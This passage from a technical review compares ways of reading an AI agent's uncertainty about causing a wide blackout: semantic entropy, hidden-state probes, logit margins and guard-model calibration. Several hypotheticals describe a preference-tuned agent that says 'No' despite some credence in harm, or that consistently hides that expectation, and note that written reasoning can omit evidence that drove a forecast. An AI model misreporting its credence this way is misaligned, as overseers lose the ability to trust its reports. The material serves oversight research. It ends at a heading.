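The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if each meant something different. The semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured would be 0.6 here because it uses only the largest group, whereas entropy also depends on how the other answers are divided.

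Another version of the measure weights each answer by its output probability instead of counting answers. The choice seems to make little difference. On five sets of questions, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84 with weighting and 0.73 to 0.85 with counting.

Both steps of the estimate can introduce errors. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that the usual number of samples gives entropies that are too low, mainly because small samples miss rare meanings. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the true entropy is 0.33, but estimates from ten samples average 0.27. Grouping errors can instead make the estimate too high. According to the review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), the second model sometimes fails to recognise that two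 answers mean the same thing, and so splits one meaning into several groups.

### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and the second model then has to compare them. Kossen and colleagues wanted to do this extra computation only during training. For each training question, they generated one answer by always taking the most probable token, and saved a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled it "high" or "low". The probe is a logistic regression that predicts this label from the saved hidden state.

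To divide high from low, they chose the cut-off that minimises the squared distances between the entropies and the mean of their own group:

Σ_low (Hᵢ − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (Hᵢ − H̄_high)²

For example, take six questions with entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30. A cut between 0.33 and 0.90 gives a total of 1.05, while a cut between 0.90 and 1.61 gives 0.78, the lowest possible. The question with an entropy of 0.33, where one of the ten answers differed from the rest, therefore gets the same label as the questions where all ten matched.

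The probe returns the probability that the entropy is above the cut-off. A reading of 0.2 means a 20% chance that the model's answers would vary a lot, not a 20% chance that an answer is wrong. *LProp* (2026), which uses the probe as a baseline for uncertainty in agents, fits a separate S-shaped curve to turn its score into a probability of failure.

Researchers can take the hidden state from the last token of the answer or from the last token of the question. With the second option, the company could get a reading before the agent begins its answer.

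### What the experiments found

Kossen and colleagues tested five models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. The questions came from four datasets covering trivia, biomedicine, Wikipedia passages and real web searches. Some models gave answers of a few words, others gave full sentences, and Llama-2-70B did both.

With short answers, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Readings taken before the answer were only slightly worse. The biomedical set, which produced some of the highest scores, contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different meanings, so their entropy tends to be low, and a probe could score well just by recognising the question type.

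Another experiment makes it less likely that the probes relied only on such shortcuts. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's readings, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

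The researchers also compared the entropy probes with correctness probes at predicting whether answers were wrong. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the two did about equally well, with average differences in AUROC ranging from 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probes to 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probes. For Llama-2-7B, correctness probes did better on most layers and datasets. But when the researchers trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, the entropy probes did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

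Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy transfers better because it is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Probes did predict entropy from the hidden states more accurately than they predicted correctness. The researchers also suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects a model is good at in one dataset, which doesn't help on a different dataset. Neither kind of probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

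### Tests on newer models

The gap to full sampling also appears in newer models. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They sampled 32 answers to each question and measured how well each method predicted errors. The table shows each method's average AUROC.

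| Method | Trivia | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from 32 answers | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Semantic-entropy probe | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Correctness probe | 0.77 | 0.68 |

On academic subjects, the correctness probe did slightly better than even full sampling. These questions need more reasoning, and earlier work had found that variation between answers is less informative for such questions. The probes were trained on the same kinds of questions the test used, so the result doesn't contradict Kossen and colleagues' finding about new tasks.

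Full sampling does much worse in some comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting errors, computed semantic entropy from five answers per question. Averaged over eight sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66 for the four main models. Perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities of a single answer, scored between 0.67 and 0.76. Tasks where the model has to call software tools are closer to the maintenance agent's work, and on these semantic entropy scored 0.60 and 0.63 for two Llama models. Using only five samples may explain some of the difference from earlier results, but the questions also differed. The eight sets included multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension.

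Researchers have since adapted the entropy probe to other uses. In *SEReDeEP*, Wang (2025) added it to an error detector for models that look up documents, and reports that this raised the detector's accuracy by 3% to 10%. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies the method to programming. Because two programs can look different and do the same thing, it groups them by behaviour, using a technique that analyses what a program does for whole classes of inputs. The electricity company could group versions of the firmware in the same way.

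For models that reason before answering, *U-Space* (2026) measures uncertainty at the marker that ends the reasoning, and can also track it from token to token. A reading at that marker may suit the maintenance agent better than one at the end of the question, because the later reading comes after the agent has worked through the consequences of the update.

### The same entropy for opposite forecasts

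All these studies use entropy to decide when not to trust an answer. The company wants to know how likely the agent thinks a blackout is, and entropy doesn't depend on which answer is the likely one. Suppose it asks the agent ten times whether the update will be safe or cause a wide blackout:

| "Safe" answers | "Blackout" answers | Share of "blackout" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
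| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Nine "safe" answers and one "blackout" give an entropy of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33, and so do nine "blackout" answers and one "safe". If the company blocked updates with high entropy, it would stop the agent when its answers were split. It would let the agent proceed when all ten answers predicted a blackout, which would clearly violate the never-knowingly-catastrophic standard.

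The company could also look at the most common answer. With only two possible meanings, an entropy of 0.33 and a majority for "safe" imply a 10% share for "blackout". However, anyone who has the ten answers can get that share by counting them. An entropy probe would remove the need to sample, but it returns only the chance that entropy is high, and the company can't recover the 10% from that.

Open-ended questions make the problem worse. If the company asks "What will happen after the update?", the agent might describe ten different harmless effects with equal probability. The entropy would be 2.30, more than three times the maximum for a question with two possible answers. A probe trained on a mixture of questions might therefore give a high reading for varied but harmless answers and a low one for any yes-or-no question about a blackout.

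### Answers that ten samples miss

If the agent would answer "blackout" 1% of the time, the chance that this answer is absent from ten samples is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If it would give that answer 0.1% of the time, which is the company's threshold, the chance is about 99%. When the answer is absent, the estimated entropy is zero, just as it would be if the agent never gave that answer.

The usual sampling settings can hide even more. Kossen and colleagues used top-p sampling with a value of 0.9. At each step, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and discards the rest. If the agent gives "No" a probability of 0.92 and "Yes" 0.08, the software keeps only "No", so the agent will never answer "Yes", however many samples the company takes.

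Output probabilities can partly make up for small samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a method that starts with a range of possible probabilities for each meaning and narrows it as answers arrive. The method also requires each meaning to be at least as probable as all the different answers seen with that meaning combined. It takes more samples for harder questions, and on average needed 59% as many as the standard method to detect errors equally well.

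The same fact can give the company an upper limit on the probability of the answers it hasn't sampled. If the agent has produced five different phrasings of "no" whose output probabilities add up to 0.9995, all other answers together can have at most 0.0005, including any that predict a blackout. This works only for very short answers, because a full sentence has so many possible phrasings that a few samples cover almost none of the total probability. The limit also applies only to what the agent would write, which may differ from its credence.

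### Confident and wrong

Semantic entropy was designed to detect errors that a model improvises, which tend to change each time it is asked. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, which produces low entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this on questions about common misconceptions, taking five answers to each. Average entropy was 0.115 when the model was wrong and 0.060 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

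The problem also occurs with ordinary questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that many of Qwen3-4B's trivia answers, including some wrong ones, had almost no semantic entropy. A correctness probe gave these answers varied scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. On trivia, semantic entropy predicted errors better than the correctness probe for Llama and Ministral, equally well for Gemma, and worse for Qwen.

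Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues then tried to control the error rate by using the scores to accept only answers below a risk limit. With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, the entropy methods could not bring the error rate among accepted answers below 15% without rejecting nearly every answer. Adding the correctness probe's score helped. Combined scores also did better in most of their other tests, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. A 15% error rate is 150 times the company's threshold, although the threshold applies to the probability of harm rather than the error rate.

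A low-entropy reading can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. The agent with the outdated map of the grid, for example, would sincerely answer "safe" every time if asked ten times.

The opposite case is worse for the standard. The preference-tuned agent that learned to answer "No" almost every time, even though its credence in a blackout was 0.05, would have almost zero semantic entropy. An agent that expected a blackout and consistently hid that expectation would also have zero entropy.

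### Training on the probability of one meaning

The company could avoid the symmetry by training a probe to predict the share of answers that mean "blackout", instead of the entropy. If one of ten answers meant "blackout" and the other nine meant "safe", the target would be 0.1. With the counts reversed, it would be 0.9. Kadavath and colleagues used similar targets for P(IK).

Such a probe could also partly solve the sampling problem. For a question where the agent says "blackout" 1% of the time, ten samples usually give a target of 0 and occasionally 0.1, but the average over many similar questions is 0.01. Log loss is lowest when the probe returns this average. If the company sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions, about 20 of the 20,000 answers would say "blackout" even if its probability were only 0.001 on every question. The company would have to switch off top-p sampling,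 and the probe would still need to recognise which questions carry the higher risk.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues have built something close to this. A language model specialised in comparing texts turns each sampled answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and a small network learns to predict the whole distribution of these vectors from the hidden state at the end of the question. The network can score any proposed answer by how well it fits the predicted distribution, so in principle it can distinguish "safe" from "blackout". The entropy of the predicted distribution alone detected errors in trivia with an AUROC of 0.71, below the ordinary entropy probe's 0.76. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) similarly predicts the distribution of the model's own later activations before the model writes the first token of its answer.

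The score from Phillips, Wu and colleagues' network is a density, not a probability. To get the probability of a blackout, the company would have to add up the density over every vector that means "blackout". "The update will cause a blackout" and "the update will not cause a blackout" share nearly all their words, so their vectors may lie close together, and a small error in the boundary between the two meanings could change the result a lot.

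Grouping would also have to be far more accurate than it is now. Someone must decide whether "a few districts may lose power for an hour" means a wide blackout. If the second model wrongly puts one in 200 harmless answers into the blackout group, the probe will learn a blackout probability of at least 0.005 for updates that the agent always calls safe, and the company will block them all.

For a direct yes-or-no question, the probe may add little, since the output probability of "Yes" already gives the share of "Yes" answers. It could be more useful when the agent reasons first, because the output probability then mostly reflects the line of reasoning the agent happened to follow. A probe at the end of the question could estimate how often the agent would answer "Yes" across all the lines of reasoning it might follow.

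A probe for one particular meaning would still be predicting the agent's answers, so even a perfect one would return almost zero for the preference-tuned agent. It might also transfer to new tasks less well than the entropy probe, if Kossen and colleagues are right that entropy probes transfer because they detect a general state of uncertainty.

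## Do hidden states hold better-calibrated confidence than the output?

A correctness probe is trained to predict whether a model's answers are right rather than what the model will say, so its reading can differ from the output. If the maintenance agent says "No" whenever the electricity company asks whether an update will cause a wide blackout, a correctness probe could return 0.95 for one update and 0.9999 for another. Since the question has only two answers, a 0.95 chance that "No" is right means a 0.05 chance of a wide blackout. P(IK) was a forerunner of this method.

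Several papers report that correctness probes outperform scores computed from the output. A probe can do this by ranking answers more accurately, which requires information that the output score lacks. It can also do this just by having a more suitable scale, but anyone with labelled data could rescale the output score to match.

### The case for hidden knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four open models answer questions from ten datasets with no length limit, then trained linear probes to predict which answers were right. Earlier probes had usually read the last token of the reply or of the question. Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness is strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows the AUROC of several scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

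| Score | Trivia | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) for the answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In another experiment, the model generated 30 answers to each question and the probe selected one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. In one of these groups, the model usually repeated the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The hidden states seemed to distinguish the rare right answer from the common wrong one.

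Probes mostly lost this advantage on datasets they weren't trained on, where they rarely did better than the lowest logit, which needs no training. The researchers' measure was also generous, because it counted a reversed ranking as a success. Probes did transfer between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent correctness in several ways, depending on the skill involved.

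Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into a definition. For a question q, take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã. A score S measures the model's knowledge of the fact as

K = share of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, ã)

K is much like an AUROC within a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its hidden states gives a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a margin too large to be chance.

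They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. A linear probe gave a higher K than any of three output scores for every model and type of question. The difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the output scores.

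One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
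| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe scores both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so its K is perfect. But its score of 0.080 for "Volvo", a correct answer, is poor as a probability. A user who accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject both correct answers. K, like AUROC, depends only on how the answers are ranked, and neither of these papers measures calibration.

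Gekhman and colleagues also found that "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples. For 9% of questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. For the electricity company, this suggests that counting an agent's answers could miss an outcome that a probe would rate as likely from the agent's hidden states.

The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on labelled answers and used the output scores as they were. Part of the difference could come from a bias in P(True) towards certain kinds of answer, which labelled examples might have corrected. A constant bias can't explain the difference, since adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves K unchanged.

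### Stated confidence and probes in forecasting

Sarfati and colleagues did measure calibration, using forecasts, which are closer to the company's problem than facts about buses. Their main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to predict news events. The model receives a question, such as which court will hold a hearing, usually with five news articles. It reasons, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right. According to the prompt, the model's reward will depend on a form of the Brier score.

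The probes were trained on forecasts for about 50,000 questions and tested on ten forecasts for each of 302 other questions. The experiment was repeated with two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, neither specially trained in forecasting. For these models, the probes were trained on about 12,000 forecasts.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
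|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecasting model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The probe's readings stayed close to the true frequencies over the whole range.

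But the two AUROCs are almost equal, so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. It had a better scale, like reading A compared with reading B in the invented table of firmware updates. A lookup table that replaces 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would also improve the scale of the stated confidence, without access to hidden states. The AUROC would stay the same because the forecasts would stay in the same order.

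Building that table would require labelled forecasts, but the probe needed them too. Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe with log loss on labelled outcomes, which fits its scale to the observed frequencies, and then compared it with the raw stated confidence. The forecasting model had been trained on the same questions, so its stated confidence had also benefited somewhat from labels, but nobody fitted a correction to it afterwards. The probe's lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain better-calibrated confidence than the output. It mainly shows that a probe trained on tens of thousands of labelled forecasts can be well calibrated.

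Some details of the experiment make even the probe's calibration less certain. Probes that used a learned weighting of the tokens ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. The best results came from a probe at layer 21 that summarises how activations vary together. Sarfati and colleagues appear to have picked it from a large sweep scored on the same test forecasts, which would make its reported ECE slightly too low.

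The probe kept its advantage on news from other sources, which makes luck a less likely explanation. On questions about sport, its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178. An error of 0.140 is still large, about three times the error on familiar questions.

The two GLM models give better evidence for hidden information because the probe also ranked their forecasts more accurately, and no lookup table that preserves the order could close that gap. However, the models often wrote a draft answer or a probability during their reasoning, which the probe could pick up. With those cases excluded, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Only 423 forecasts remained for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the uncertainty range for its advantage included zero.

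Other tests suggest that the forecasting model's probe and its stated confidence draw on much the same information. The researchers removed one news article at a time, or added a misleading one, and recorded how the probe's reading and the stated probability changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.57 and went in the same direction in 84% of cases. The written reasoning reflected the evidence less reliably. In 23% of the cases where removing an article clearly moved the stated probability, the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. A company that audits only the agent's written reasoning could miss evidence that influenced a forecast, while the probe would often register it.

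Reasoning also changed the confidence surprisingly little. Probes that read the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. A larger forecasting model from the same family stated nearly the same confidence when it had to answer without reasoning, and it gave the same answer as with reasoning in 67% of cases. Forecasting from news articles may not require many steps, but working out what firmware will do to a power grid probably does. The company therefore shouldn't assume that a probe reading taken before the model reasons would be as good for that task.

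### What happens when both readings use labels

Sarfati and colleagues made a fairer comparison in mathematics. They trained probes on about 4,000 problems and tested them on 580 answers to harder competition problems. They also used labels to rescale the token probabilities and the stated confidence by fitting a rising step function, much like the lookup table above.

For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the best output score, and an ECE of 0.083, against 0.270 for the rescaled token probabilities. A scale fitted to the easier problems was badly wrong for the harder ones, though the probe's scale remained more accurate. In this case, using hidden states improved calibration more than fitting a curve to the output did.

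The result was different for a version of the model trained with DCPO, a form of reinforcement learning that treats the reasoning and the stated confidence as separate tasks. The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865, but the rescaled stated confidence had a lower ECE, 0.125 against 0.143. The rescaled confidence could also do better than the probe on problems similar to those used for fitting.

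In these results, the probe's advantage in ranking was small or absent for the two models trained for their task and larger for the three that weren't. Training that rewards accurate confidence may bring information to the output that would otherwise stay in the hidden states. Five models are too few to establish this, and the tasks also differed.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, used the extra information in hidden states to improve the accuracy of small models that answer questions about images. Their method samples several short answers and weights each answer's vote by a probe's estimate that it is correct. Removing the probe's weights lowered accuracy on visual mathematics by up to 4.8 percentage points, whereas weights based on token probabilities improved on simple majority voting by at most 0.6 points. They suggest that after misreading a diagram, a model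 writes a fluent, confident answer even though its hidden states still reflect uncertainty about the image. Their probe also takes some token probabilities as input, so its advantage doesn't come from hidden states alone.

Tan and colleagues trained a second probe to predict, partway through a long piece of reasoning, whether it would end in a correct answer. For the smallest model, this probe had an ECE of 0.007. But the reasoning succeeded at just 9.5% of the points they checked, so always predicting 0.095 would have given an ECE of zero. The probe's AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72 is better evidence that it was useful.

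### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues asked how much of the supposedly hidden information is already in the logits. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest output score is the logit margin:

m = z(YES) − z(NO)

The network computes each logit by multiplying its final hidden state h by a set of output weights. The margin can therefore also be written as

m = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

The margin is a linear probe whose weights come from the model's own training and whose constant is zero. A trained probe can improve on it by using an earlier layer, better weights or a different constant. The margin is a natural baseline because it should keep the information that matters to the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues found in *What do your logits know?* (2026) that, in models that process images, the logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly contain information that can change the response.

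Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered "YES" to every logic question, had largely the right weights, since its margin ranked the conclusions nearly as well as the probe did. The main problem was the constant, which left the average margin 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Villuri and colleagues raised its accuracy to 81% by moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.93. They fitted the cut-off on 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each form. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

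A margin of 2.93 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for "YES" when only the two answers are counted. The model therefore gave "YES" a probability of about 0.95 for conclusions it could hardly classify. If the same bias affected the maintenance agent, a credence of 0.001 in a blackout would produce a reading of 0.018. Correcting the bias isn't enough to make the margin a calibrated probability, because its slope could also be wrong. Villuri and colleagues call their correction "calibration", but they measured accuracy at a single cut-off and did not report an ECE.

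Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the cut-off. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 82%, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89. Worked examples had a similar effect on P(True) in the 2022 experiments.

The bias depends heavily on wording. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of five models, three phrasings, several pairs of answer words and two orders of the options. Accuracy was lower in combinations whose average margin was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A cut-off fitted to one phrasing was only 63% to 75% accurate on phrasings whose bias differed by two standard deviations. The company would need to fit a new cut-off whenever it changed the question.

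The gap between the margin and the probe was smaller in larger models:

| Qwen3 model | AUROC, margin | AUROC, probe | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy with fitted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 50% | 81% |
| 4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 93% | 93% |
| 8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 85% | 94% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". In most of those cases, its logits were still higher for the correct answer.

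### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing the margin with a probe gives Villuri and colleagues a way to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than guesses. They distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a different cut-off or worked examples |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | access to hidden states |
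| Absent | near chance | near chance | more computation, such as reasoning |

On the logic questions, the problem was mostly miscalibration. When the task was to follow an ant along a long path on a grid, the information seemed close to absent, since the margin (AUROC 0.54) and the probe (0.58) did little better than chance. On short paths, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the hidden states held some information that the margin didn't reveal. A failed linear probe can't prove that information is absent, because the model may represent it in a form that the probe cannot read.

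The table does not cover every fault. When the researchers replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. Its ranking was almost perfectly backwards, so a company that relied on it would tend to approve the updates it should block. Reversing the margin's sign would have fixed the ranking, but moving the cut-off would not.

Even in the larger models, the hidden states held a little information that was missing from the output. The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and a probe recovered the right answer for 63% of them. In a system that takes thousands of actions, such cases could matter more than the 0.01 difference in AUROC suggests.

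Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their evidence is good for their own task but much less convincing for the results of Orgad and colleagues and of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared rankings, which a constant bias does not affect. On trivia, P(True), which is computed from the probability of a single word much like the margin, still ranked answers much less accurately than the probe did in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The relevant information may reach the output more fully when a model checks a short logical argument than when it recalls an obscure fact.

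### What the visible answer gives away

Part of the probes' success may come from information visible in the answer. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write a logical conclusion instead of judging one. They compared probes with a simple classifier that used ten visible features, such as the answer's length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, the visible features predicted correctness on unfamiliar arguments with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not improve the predictions further.

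The labelling method matters too. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the right keywords, 15.7% of answers passed, compared with only 5.5% when two strong language models judged them strictly. A probe can score well on keyword labels by detecting which words are present, without detecting whether the conclusion is valid. Orgad and colleagues used simple rules to label most of their datasets, so some of their high AUROCs may have a similar cause, although their answers were often just a name or a number, which leaves fewer visible clues.

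Questions with a fixed answer format remove these clues but can introduce others. On the logic questions, a probe given only the conclusion had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for a probe also given the premises. Many of the false conclusions were less plausible as sentences. When the false conclusion used the same words with their roles exchanged, the AUROCs were 0.59 and 0.92, so the full probe must have used the premises as well. A comparable check for the maintenance agent would be to train a classifier on the text of the update plans alone. If it predicted failures as well as a probe did, the company would gain nothing from the agent's hidden states.

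### Does calibration lost in tuning survive inside?

Preference-tuned models often output badly calibrated probabilities. Their hidden states might still contain the original probabilities, with the miscalibration arising only in the last step before the output. The evidence for this is incomplete because none of these studies compares a probe's ECE before and after preference tuning.

Villuri and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of two Qwen3 models. The base version of the 0.6B model already answered "YES" almost every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and an AUROC of 0.91. Both versions of the 4B model were almost unbiased. Tuning neither created the bias in the small model nor removed it. It may have made the bias worse, but the two versions need different prompt formats, which makes their figures hard to compare. When the tuned 0.6B model received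 the base model's prompt, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.60. This kind of bias therefore seems to come from the initial training of small models and to have little to do with the overconfidence that appeared in GPT-4 after tuning.

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on base and tuned models, to recognise trivia questions that a model answers correctly at least half the time. The AUROC was 0.88 for the base version of Mistral-7B and 0.82 for the tuned version. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.86 for the base version and 0.81 for the tuned version. Much of the information remained after tuning, but perhaps not all of it. The versions also differed in which questions they answered correctly, so the probes didn't face identical tasks.

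The hidden states still carry information that separates right answers from wrong ones. It is harder to establish whether they still hold a calibrated probability, because a correctness probe gets its scale from the labels. If a hidden feature tends to be higher for right answers, fitting a curve to it with log loss can produce calibrated readings even if the model contains nothing that resembles a probability. We would therefore expect the low ECEs that Sarfati and colleagues obtained from the tuned GLM models whether or not those models hold a calibrated probability.

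A more direct test would be to fit a probe to the base model's hidden states and apply it unchanged to the tuned model. If its readings still matched the frequencies, tuning would have preserved the scale. A failure would be harder to interpret, since tuning may move the same information to a different direction in the hidden states. Researchers could then refit the direction on one set of questions and check whether the original slope and constant still gave calibrated probabilities.

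The difference matters for the agent that has learned to say "No" because that answer usually earns a reward. If its margin for "Yes" still rises with its credence in a blackout, the company could use labelled outcomes to correct the margin without reading the hidden states. If tuning has changed the order, so that a higher margin no longer means a higher credence, rescaling would not help and the company would need the hidden states. It would also need labels to train the probe, and records of routine updates may contain very few cases in which "No" was wrong.

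## How well calibrated are existing readings of harm?

Few labels exist for wide blackouts, but there are many for harms that people can judge just by reading a text. Developers use these labels to build guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and to train probes, which check a model's hidden states for signs of danger. Both return a number between 0 and 1, which the electricity company could easily mistake for the probability of a blackout.

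### Guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Given the text and a set of rules, it outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Its score comes from the logits of those two words, converted to probabilities that sum to 1.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. All nine could classify replies, and six could also classify requests. The average ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.29 for requests and from 0.11 to 0.28 for replies. The guards tended to be overconfident. Several reported confidence above 0.9 for most of their classifications, which their accuracy did not justify.

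Calibration varied widely between the benchmarks behind these averages. Llama-Guard, the first version of Meta's guard, had an ECE of 0.09 on one set of requests and 0.68 on another. Calibration was also poor on requests designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. The guard WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.93 on these requests, meaning it caught most harmful ones with few false alarms, but its ECE was 0.35. On replies to such requests, its ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.37, depending on which chatbot wrote the replies.

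Liu and colleagues used Llama-Guard3 to score a blank reply to 100 safe requests and to 100 unsafe ones. The average probability of "safe" was 0.63 after the safe requests and 0.16 after the unsafe ones. A blank reply can't do any harm, so the guard's scores depended partly on the requests. If the company used a guard to assess the consequences of an update, it might similarly get a score for the subject of the conversation.

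### How much a correction can repair

Liu and colleagues tried to recalibrate the scores without retraining the guards. They fitted a temperature for each guard on one benchmark and applied it to the others. This lowered the average ECE on replies by at most about 0.03 for eight of the nine guards and raised it for the ninth, which had been the best calibrated.

Contextual calibration, another of their methods, needs no labelled examples. It runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the guard's bias. It then divides the probability of each label k by that bias and rescales:

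p′(k) ∝ p(k | text) / p(k | blank)

Llama-Guard3 gives a blank request a 0.905 probability of being safe. If a real request also gets 0.905, the correction changes that to 0.5, because the request scored no safer than a blank one.

The method lowered the average ECE on requests for five of the six guards, again by no more than 0.03. It raised WildGuard's from 0.14 to 0.24, probably because WildGuard gives a blank request a 0.995 probability of being safe. If WildGuard then gives a real request a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, the correction raises this to 0.67. A blank request is safe, but the method assumes that a guard should give it equal probabilities of being safe and unsafe. The higher the probability of "safe" a guard gives the blank request, the more the correction raises its probabilities of harm for real requests.

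Hu's newer study, *Safety-Flag* (2026), reports a much larger improvement. Hu asked six general-purpose models whether to flag about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. All six were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled texts and tested it on the other half, so the test texts came from familiar sources, whereas Liu and colleagues tested their temperatures on unfamiliar ones. The two studies also used different systems, but temperature scaling sometimes helped preference-tuned models much less on a new source too.

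### A low average error can hide missed harm

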